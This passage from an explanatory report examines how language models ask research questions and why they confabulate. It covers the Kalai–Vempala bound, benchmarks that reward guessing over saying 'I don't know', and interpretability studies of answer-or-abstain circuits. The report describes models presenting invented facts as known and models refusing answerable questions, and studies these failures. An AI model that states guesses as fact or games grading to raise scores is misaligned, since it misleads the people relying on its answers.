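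The researchers built their benchmark, RQ-Bench, using highly cited computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026. Language models identified the earlier works that had most influenced each paper, extracted the paper's contributions, and inferred which gaps in the earlier works those contributions addressed. From these, a model reconstructed the questions behind the paper. This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. Human checkers looked at 50 of the questions and agreed that the papers addressed all 50.

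Six models then received the earlier works, but not the later paper, and wrote five questions each. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also judged the questions, scoring each from 0 to 3 for originality, how well it addressed a gap, and *non-obviousness*, meaning that it was more than the next experiment any reader would suggest. A model's best question beat the authors' question only if both judges scored it higher.

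The judges did this in two ways, scoring questions one at a time (*standalone*) and together (*comparative*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest win rates in both settings:

| GPT-5.5 against the authors | Standalone wins (ties) | Comparative wins (ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 27% (59%) | 49% (37%) |
| Originality | 38% (44%) | 46% (38%) |
| Addressing a gap | 53% (46%) | 63% (33%) |

If the judges are right, GPT-5.5 asks better questions than the authors of influential papers, at least when it has five attempts. To check, Sinhahajari and colleagues asked two experts to compare 50 pairs for non-obviousness, without telling them which question came from the model. The experts reached the opposite verdict:

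| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

In the AlphaZero case, GPT-5.5 generated a question about shogi's entering-king rule, under which a game can be decided by counting pieces once a king has reached the opponent's side. The question was how AlphaZero's board representation and final scoring would have to change for it to play well under that rule. Both model judges chose this question over the one about language models, which both experts preferred.

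The shogi question is precise and answerable, and the AlphaZero paper does not already contain it. But it would interest few people outside shogi programming, whereas the authors' question applies a technique from games to a much larger problem. The judges may have missed this difference because they were instructed to compare each question only with the background papers and to ignore outside knowledge of the field. By that standard, an obscure detail can count as highly original because the paper didn't mention it.

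### Narrow questions and unreliable judges

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were small adjustments to the background papers. To measure this, Sinhahajari and colleagues had the model judges score *source-boundedness*, the extent to which a question depends on the source paper's own method, data or results. On a scale from 0 to 3, where lower is broader, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's broadest questions averaged 1.17. The problem did not show up in a simple measure of similarity in wording and topic, by which the authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers than the models' were.

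The researchers conclude that narrowness largely accounts for the experts' preferences, because the judges' source-boundedness verdicts agreed with Expert 1's choices in 72% to 76% of pairs. Most of that agreement would be expected by chance. The judges found the authors' question broader in 82% to 90% of pairs, and Expert 1 preferred the authors' question in 78%, so they would agree on roughly 66% to 71% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. The judges' agreement with Expert 2 was no better than chance. Narrowness clearly distinguishes the two groups of questions on average, but it does not explain much about which question an expert will prefer in a given pair.

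Some of the narrowness also came from the instructions. The researchers had originally told the models to write specific questions and not to introduce themes from outside the supplied papers, which would have ruled out a leap from board games to language models. When the researchers removed these instructions, Gemini's questions became as broad as the authors' on the judges' scale, but the experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of a new sample of 50 pairs.

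The human questions had other advantages. They came from highly cited papers, so they represent successful human questions rather than typical ones. The researchers who asked them could also draw on a career's reading across the wider field, while the models were given only a few papers. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5's questions were worse than very good human ones under these conditions, but not that they were worse than the questions most researchers ask.

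A much larger study supports the warning about model judges. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Bao, Wu and colleagues tested whether automated methods could tell which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. All the existing methods performed near chance, and a model that could search the web chose correctly only 43% of the time.

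But when Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on the scientists' ratings, its accuracy on novelty rose to 69% in biology and 64% in social science. In a separate set of conference submissions, human reviewers agreed with each other's preferences 61% of the time. General-purpose models may therefore judge novelty poorly only because nobody has trained them to. Still, the trained model learned only what scientists find novel, and scientists can misjudge novelty.

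### Hypotheses before a conclusion

A researcher who has found a gap can also propose explanations right away. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this step with HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer operations and accident investigation. In a typical task, servers suddenly start to fail and the logs are incomplete. A good response gives several different possible causes, such as a memory leak or a deadlock between services, and the evidence that would distinguish between them.

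The cases come from finished documents that already contain the conclusion, so a model rewrote each one to remove it. For an accident report, the rewrite keeps the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history but leaves out the official cause. For a scientific paper, it combines the paper's background with earlier literature and leaves out the paper's hypothesis. A second model checked the drafts for leaks and sent faulty ones back. Human experts approved 92% of a sample of 60 cases.

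Fifteen models proposed hypotheses, and another model compared them in pairs. The comparison also included the hypotheses extracted from the original documents, without identifying their source. These ranked fourth, behind those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and a second model judge ranked them seventh. Experts in three of the fields produced rankings similar to the first judge's, although agreement was much weaker in biomedicine than in finance.

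This does not establish that the top three models propose better hypotheses than scientists and investigators. The detailed expert rankings cover only the AI models, so they don't confirm where the human hypotheses rank. The human hypotheses were also not tested as originally written, because GPT-5.4, one of the competing models, had extracted and reworded them. Their rank also depended heavily on the method of comparison. In a larger ranking that included models using extra analytic tools, the human hypotheses came eighth out of 31 when the judge compared answers in pairs, but first when the same judge scored each answer separately. In RQ-Bench, side-by-side comparison also favoured the models.

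HypoArena is better evidence of how well models make conjectures than of how well they find gaps. The instructions for preparing the social science cases required each text to end at an unresolved tension, so a model did not have to notice that something was missing. HypoArena rates how well a hypothesis fits the evidence and how useful it would be to investigate, but does not test whether it is true.

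### Trained to answer, not to ask

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that models are predictably weak at asking questions because of how developers build and evaluate them. He describes himself as a straight-A student who could predict exam questions but became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks it is a mistake to see Einstein as a scaled-up version of such a student. Wolf also compares Copernicus, who put the sun at the centre against the accepted knowledge of his day, to a model going against its training data.

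Wolf argues that developers reward models for being compliant assistants and measure progress with exams that have known answers, so scores can rise even if models get no better at asking questions. He calls what models currently do "manifold filling", meaning that they fill in the spaces between things people already know. He compares this to Go, where even a brilliant move solves a problem defined by the rules. In a later version of the comparison, reported by Fortune (2025), asking original questions is like inventing the game.

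Wolf also wrote that models had not yet generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Models' mathematical results since then make that claim out of date, but they do not refute his main argument, because he expected models to produce elegant proofs soon and said these would not count as the kind of breakthrough he meant.

His CRISPR example is less persuasive than the one about Copernicus. He writes that scientists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, until Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes 25 years later. But the 1987 report stated that CRISPR's function was unknown, and experiments demonstrated its immune role only in 2007. The path to gene editing therefore began with a published gap in knowledge, and much of the work consisted of pursuing that gap rather than defying a consensus.

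RQ-Bench gives Wolf some support, since GPT-5.5's questions stayed close to the papers it had read and experts found them more obvious. In another result that gives Wolf some support, Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested proposed null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect or relationship, less often than human scientists did. A researcher who wants to ask whether everyone is wrong about something often needs a null hypothesis.

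Other results fit Wolf's diagnosis less well. Removing a few instructions made Gemini's questions much broader, so part of the apparent lack of boldness comes from following the prompt. Wolf could reply that this obedience is exactly his complaint. But the models in Zyskind's experiment usually identified open questions correctly when they had to commit to an answer, which suggests that at least some of the weakness is in their default responses. None of these experiments compares a model trained to answer with one trained to ask, so they can't show that the training is the cause. One way to test this would be to use a trained judge like Bao and colleagues' to reward a model for questions that experts find novel.

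Wolf also sets a standard that nearly all working scientists would fail, since he estimates that paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year. Rayleigh's letter about nitrogen identified a gap in the field's knowledge that led to a new column of the periodic table, though it did not challenge a worldview. Models might become useful at finding gaps like that one well before they can do what Copernicus did. The available tests do not settle how close models are to finding such gaps, partly because models taking them are told to look for a gap. Rayleigh found his while trying to measure the densities of gases accurately, without being asked to look for anything strange.

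### Gaps without an answer key

An examiner can mark a proof or a date of birth as right or wrong, but if nobody has pursued a gap, there is no record of what pursuing it would have led to. Benchmarks therefore have to use imperfect substitutes for the answer.

One way to test a model is to check whether it rediscovers the question that a paper's researchers pursued. On RQ-Bench's scale from 0 to 4, GPT-5.5's closest questions averaged 1.33, where 1 means the same topic but a different question. Sinhahajari and colleagues rightly don't treat this as failure, because the same papers can support many good questions. The comparison also can't show when a model's question is better than the researchers' own.

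Another option is to check hypotheses against later research. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) uses a system to generate hypotheses from a changing literature, then checks which ones match other researchers' work in a separate pool of papers. A different model, which does not see that pool, scores the hypotheses for novelty and for how precisely they identify a gap. Matches are harder to dismiss than a judge's opinion, but they reward a system for predicting what researchers were going to do anyway, and an important question that nobody took up counts as a miss.

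Experts can recognise a good question that nobody has pursued, but the two experts in the RQ-Bench study agreed on only 60% of pairs. Wolf suggests testing whether a model with no access to information about a recent discovery starts to produce the right questions. This test doesn't rely on taste, because the examiners know that the question led to a discovery, but it can only use questions that somebody eventually answered.

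The most direct test of a model's question is to investigate it, but this may take years and still be inconclusive. In 1785, Cavendish found a small bubble of gas left over from his experiments on air, which was identified as mostly argon only in the 1890s. A benchmark based on the chemistry of the century after 1785 would have given a model no credit for asking what was in the bubble.

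## Why models invent answers where they lack knowledge

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so, offer a guess labelled as one, or present a guess as fact. The third is *confabulation*, which most researchers call hallucination. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. Kalai actually wrote *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001.

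All three invented titles sound like the work of a computer scientist in Kalai's field, which makes the errors hard to spot. Several causes combine to produce such answers. The best understood is statistical, and it would cause errors even if every sentence in the training data were true.

### Estimating what the data never showed

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded ten birds: four sparrows, three blackbirds, a robin, a wren and a heron. We can estimate the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species by checking, for each recorded bird, whether its species appears among the other nine. Only the robin, the wren and the heron would be new, so the chance is about 30%.

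This method is *Good–Turing estimation*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of all outcomes not yet observed. The estimate is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, n. Its typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the underlying probabilities are.

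The same reasoning applies to facts in a body of text. A *monofact* is a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data. If monofacts make up 20% of the facts of some kind in the training documents, then about 20% of the facts of that kind in new documents will be ones that did not appear in the training data.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower limit on how often a model invents facts. Their standard example is a sentence reporting that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Text contains countless reports like this, and a reader who has not seen a particular one usually cannot work out whether it is true. The proof rests on four assumptions:

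1. Each training document contains at most one such statement.
2. Every statement in the training data is true.
3. Far more false statements of this kind are possible than true ones.
4. Given the training data, all the statements it lacks are equally likely to be true, and all have the same expected frequency in real text.

The proof also treats the documents as independent samples from a world that does not change. Kalai and Vempala chose these favourable conditions to show that confabulation does not require bad data.

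Calibration is defined here by grouping together all statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. The model is calibrated if each group turns up as often in its output as in real text. The usual definition compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.

A calibrated model gives the unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text, which is the missing mass. But almost all the unseen statements are false, and the training data give no hint as to which ones are true. Nearly all of that probability therefore falls on falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%,

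hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is now the number of training documents. Suppose the monofact rate for reports of people's lunches is 20% and the miscalibration is 2%. Leaving out the last two terms, at least about 18% of the lunch reports that the model generates will be false. The omitted terms are often small. With a million training documents, the last one subtracts 0.7 percentage points, and if false reports outnumber true ones by a million to one, the other subtracts 0.03.

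The terms are not always negligible. A birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the third term would be 300/364, or 82%, which would make the bound useless. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues fixed this problem with a related theorem that also covers prompts and "I don't know" replies. Its corresponding term for birthdays is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, a monofact rate of 20% and a miscalibration of 2%, the theorem implies an error rate of at least about 17%.

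Kalai and Vempala also showed that this lower limit cannot be much higher in general. They described a program that mostly repeats known facts but otherwise picks an unseen statement at random, which it does at a frequency proportional to the monofact rate. The program would be a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

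Pretraining pushes models towards this kind of calibration. If a model could improve its predictions by scaling all its higher probabilities up or down together, further training would make that adjustment. OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. This fits the account, although OpenAI measured a different kind of calibration.

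Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally and found that hallucination varied with the monofact rate and miscalibration, but the strength of the effect differed considerably between kinds of model and data. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why rare facts lead to hallucination than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

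### What the bound leaves out

The bound applies only to *arbitrary* facts, such as what someone ate last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Other facts are *systematic*. For example, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen that pair. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about systematic facts.

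The bound also does not explain the invented references that chatbots became notorious for. Most publications appear in several places, such as their authors' CVs, library indexes and other papers, so few are monofacts. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may invent references because it lacks the capacity to store every title along with the rest of its training data.

The 2023 proof concerns a model that writes without a prompt and whose output resembles its training text. It gives no error rate for questions unlike that text, and it does not imply that a model will be wrong about an open scientific problem.

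The fourth assumption also describes science poorly, because existing knowledge makes some untested claims much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption to extend the bound to discovery. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without just the part about equal expected frequency, the bound weakens as the training data grow and eventually becomes vacuous.

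Kalai and colleagues later derived the result from a broader one, which concerns a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors of a similar kind. A language model can take this test by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on the test. If it misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

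Models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. A better model can therefore eliminate this error, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday if its training data never mentioned it.

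### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a test of 365 strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses would average one correct answer and about 364 false claims, yet it would rank above a model that always abstains and scores zero.

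Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details. The researchers argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not change much as long as the best-known rankings reward guessing.

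Their solution is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading, t is zero, so a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

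If the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, an examiner can also change it and check whether the model adjusts. A model that answers just as many questions when the penalty for an error is 9 points as when it is 1 is not using its uncertainty to decide when to answer.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that guessing raises test scores. How much this affects training is harder to establish, since a developer can value high scores without grading answers the same way in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct influence on training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so an invented answer can earn a higher reward than "I don't know".

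An older experiment shows that rewards can have this effect. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, with two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for an error. The first scheme also took away 3 points for abstaining, so a guess could never score worse than abstaining. The second gave 0 points for abstaining, so answering raised the expected score only if the answer was more than 60% likely to be right. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first scheme guessed more and the other abstained more.

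### Learning what an answer looks like

Kang and colleagues found that confabulation can also come from the examples developers use in fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from sample questions and answers. If an example concerns something the model already knows from pretraining, the model can learn to connect the question with the right answer. This is much harder when the subject is unfamiliar, but the model can still improve its predictions by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It then follows this pattern when answering other unfamiliar questions.

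To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. As the subjects of new questions became less familiar, the model chose more evenly between B and C and largely ignored A and D. Another copy, trained with the answers to unfamiliar questions spread evenly over all four letters, drifted towards choosing all four equally.

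They then used trivia questions with written answers. A model trained to give the correct answer to every example gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar examples, also gave that reply to unfamiliar new questions. A third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but these were assigned to examples at random, and its abstentions were unrelated to what it knew. Learning to abstain on unfamiliar questions therefore depended on which examples had that reply.

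Developers who fine-tune a model on accurate, detailed answers about subjects it doesn't know may therefore teach it to invent details. The experiments used one small, now outdated model, but the mechanism does not depend on the model's size.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

More recent research looks inside the model for the decision to answer or abstain. In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they had the model continue a text saying that Michael Batkin "plays the sport of", it supplied pickleball, but when they asked it as a chatbot which sport he plays, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

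The researchers found a group of features that promote such apologetic replies. These "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model reply "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin case, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan case, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

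In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues found a similar mechanism. They identified patterns in a pretrained model that distinguish known from unknown names, and used them to make the model's chatbot version refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent facts about unknown ones. Fine-tuning apparently repurposed a form of recognition that the model had already learned.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, it answered that it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.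 This could explain at least some of the invented references that the Kalai–Vempala bound does not.

The evidence covers only a few prompts, and the researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to produce interesting effects. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers acknowledge that they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

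If familiar terms can suppress the default refusal, models may be particularly likely to invent answers to open scientific questions. The phrase "dark matter" is as familiar to a model as Michael Jordan's name, although nobody knows what dark matter is. But people often write that its composition is unknown, so a model can learn to repeat that. Invented answers are probably more likely for obscure gaps, where every term in the question is familiar but few people have written that the answer is unknown.

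### When the warning signal is too weak

A model can detect that something is wrong and still invent an answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that perfectly separated invented places from real ones in the test. But when the model was asked for the capital of the nonexistent "Norlandia", a much stronger tendency to copy the start of that name dominated its output. The detecting pattern even made words of refusal slightly less likely.

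Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model began its reply, they compared its highest-scoring opening for an answer with its highest-scoring opening for an admission such as "I don't know". The higher-scoring opening of the two matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several steps of reasoning but lacked one of the necessary documents. The models did distinguish these from answerable questions. For a pair with one of each, the difference between the two scores showed which was answerable about 81% of the time. But the models favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

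To find which components make a model answer or abstain, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and observed which gates stayed open when pushed to close, or closed when pushed to open. Typically about 5% of the components mattered. Those that promoted an answer tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstention acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions, but even amplifying the abstention-promoting components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

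This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's account, in which refusal is the default and familiarity overrides it. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, so both descriptions may be correct. More importantly, in both accounts a model sometimes confabulates even though it has information about its own ignorance, because that information has too little influence on the reply.

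Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small program to read the relevant components and decide whether the model should answer. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points, to 81%, and cut refusals of answerable questions from 32% to 12.7%. It reduced confabulation less, with the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered falling from about 30% to 25%, if the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the reported averages suggest.

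### How often current models confabulate

The rate of invented answers varies so much between models and tests that no single figure is meaningful. Like the test with invented microbes, *PhantomBench* (2026) uses concepts that do not exist. It finds that models treat them much as they treat real but rare ones, so invented concepts are a convenient way to study errors about obscure facts, which are otherwise hard to check in large numbers.

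The technology site Live in the Future compared three leading models from earlier in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It reported hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, although all three had an accuracy of about 57%. These figures make sense if the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, which is how the last column of the table interprets it. The site's conclusion that GPT-5.5 gives about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every correct one can't be right, because 86% of all answers can't be wrong if 57% are correct.

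| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 57% | 50% | about 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 57% | 36% | about 15% |

These figures are second-hand and partly rounded, but the difference is large. One model can make up answers more than twice as often as another that knows about as much. This fits the view that confabulation depends heavily on how developers train a model to behave when it is unsure, as well as on how much it knows. Nguyen and colleagues also cite large evaluations in which making models larger or letting them reason longer did not reliably get them to abstain.

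Assessing a scientific claim often requires recognising that the available evidence is insufficient. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents a system that breaks a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. For example, the claim that a drug prevents strokes in older patients involves conditions about the patients, the treatment and the outcome. A separate model checks each condition against sentences from the scientific literature. The system then supports the claim, rejects it or reports that the evidence is insufficient. It can also abstain when its confidence is low.

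Abdaljalil and colleagues measure the result by *coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. Suppose a system is asked 100 questions, answers them all, and gets 30 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 30%. If it answers only the 60 questions it is most confident about and gets 9 wrong, its coverage falls to 60% and its risk to 15%.

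Six language models, tested on scientific claims from SciFact and biomedical questions from PubMedQA, differed only modestly in accuracy when they had to answer everything. Abstaining when their confidence was low substantially reduced their error rate while they still answered a moderate share of the questions. For a scientist using such a system, setting a good confidence threshold may therefore matter more than choosing the best model.

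However, the confidence score depends only on the essential condition with the clearest evidence for or against it. On PubMedQA, the system can therefore answer "yes" with high confidence when one condition has strong support and another has no evidence. That combination is common at the edge of a field, where researchers have established only part of a claim.

### Is confabulation inevitable?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala, however, warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, despite the "must" in their paper's title. Their result applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated in their sense and more truthful.

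Kalai and colleagues argue that a model need not hallucinate, because it can abstain. For example, a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer what those cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. In a summary for OpenAI, they add that people often confuse avoiding false answers with answering every question correctly, which no model will ever do because some questions have no available answer.

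This refutes the strict claim that every language model must confabulate, but it does not show that a broadly useful model can avoid confabulating entirely. The database program succeeds because it can identify exactly which questions it can answer. Real models can do this only imperfectly, so they will give some false answers, some needless refusals, or both.

Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the components that promote abstention. The share of unanswerable questions that received an answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that the models refused rose from 32% to 41.5%. Simply making a model more cautious reduces one error and increases the other, whereas a better signal of ignorance would reduce both.

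Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A cautious model could therefore avoid errors by keeping to a narrow set of safe statements, but it would leave out some valid ones.

Abstaining has the greatest downside on questions that no one in the field has answered. A model that replied "I don't know" to all of them would make no false claims, but it would also never offer a conjecture to test.

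## How a conjecture differs from a confabulation

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to explain why a known one strayed from its predicted orbit. He was right about the first, Neptune, but the second, Vulcan, does not exist. He argued the same way both times, so we cannot tell a discovery from a mistake by the form of the argument.

### One argument, two planets

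By the 1840s, Uranus had clearly departed from the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Le Verrier, and independently John Couch Adams in England, assumed that Newton was right and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the departures. According to *A History of Dark Matter* (2016), the Berlin astronomer Johann Galle found the planet within one degree of the predicted position on the evening he received Le Verrier's letter.

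Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts over time, and the pull of the known planets does not explain 43 arcseconds of that shift per century, about an eightieth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that a planet or a belt of asteroids inside Mercury's orbit caused the extra shift. Astronomers searched for half a century, often during total eclipses, and found nothing. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the extra shift without another planet.

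Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, describe each case as a choice between adding a new object and changing the theory. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel proposed a change of theory for Uranus too, suggesting that gravity might vary from one body to another, but experiments ruled this out. A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. Physicists face the same choice over dark matter, because a different theory of gravity might also account for the motions of galaxies.

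The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses Neptune as an example of inference to the best explanation. It also gives a common reason why such inferences fail. People can only compare the explanations they have thought of, and the one they choose may be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". In 1859 nobody had thought of curved spacetime, so Le Verrier could not compare it with Vulcan.

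Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, argues that inferences of this kind are justified by background facts rather than by a universal form of reasoning. Those facts differed somewhat between Neptune and Vulcan. Astronomers had recognised Uranus as a planet only in 1781, so they could easily have missed a fainter one further out. A planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been easier to see, which is why Le Verrier also considered asteroids. This difference made Vulcan less likely than Neptune but did not rule it out.

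### Status, evidence and testing

Vulcan was a reasonable conjecture in 1859. In January 1860 Le Verrier announced it as a discovery, because a country doctor had reported seeing a small black dot cross the Sun. As *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) recounts, Le Verrier admitted that this object could not be massive enough to disturb Mercury as observed, but he still firmly believed in Vulcan. When the planet failed to appear on the dates he predicted, he revised its orbit and predicted new dates. His claim had changed little since 1859, but he now presented it as a fact.

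Peirce's schema for abduction concludes only that there is reason to suspect that a hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading of Peirce on which adopting a hypothesis this way means treating it as worth investigating, not as true or confirmed. A model that confabulates, by contrast, presents its claim as something already known.

Adding "possibly" does not turn a confabulation into a useful conjecture. If a chatbot had put "possibly" before the title it invented for Kalai's dissertation, its reply would have been more honest, but the title would still have been based on what dissertations in the field are usually called. It would have been the same if Kalai had written about something else in that field. Le Verrier, by contrast, calculated Neptune's position from the motion of Uranus, and a different motion would have given a different position.

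A good label therefore includes what the claim rests on and how it could fail. Le Verrier could have written that if Newton's theory holds close to the Sun, there must be unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, and that eclipses are the best time to look for it. That statement would have remained valid when searches failed to find Vulcan, and the failed searches would have become evidence against the assumption that Newton's theory holds close to the Sun.

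Labelling a conjecture as one also lets others build on it before anyone can test it. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle, now called the neutrino, because a type of radioactive decay otherwise seemed to violate a conservation law. Enrico Fermi used the particle in his 1934 theory of that decay, but direct evidence for it came only in 1956.

Readers cannot tell whether a claim is a conjecture or a confabulation from its appearance alone. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures and has produced detailed ones where none exist. Such errors are harder to notice at the frontiers of knowledge, where scientists lack familiarity with the subject.

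*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of automated research, argues that validating a new hypothesis depends on tracing the reasoning behind it. Tracing can reveal that a model copied an idea, but it is not always needed to find out whether the idea is true. Galle could check Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune's position by comparing the sky with a star chart, even though Le Verrier, like Adams, had greatly overestimated the planet's distance.

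If testing a conjecture matters more than where it came from, even hallucinations might be useful. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that they could provide a steady stream of new conjectures. Whether that stream is worth having depends on how much each test costs and how many of the conjectures are true.

### If every new statement were equally doubtful

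Under the assumptions of the Kalai–Vempala bound, almost none of a model's new statements would be true. In *Innovation*, Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava extend this conclusion to models that may not be calibrated, while still assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They say that a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data.

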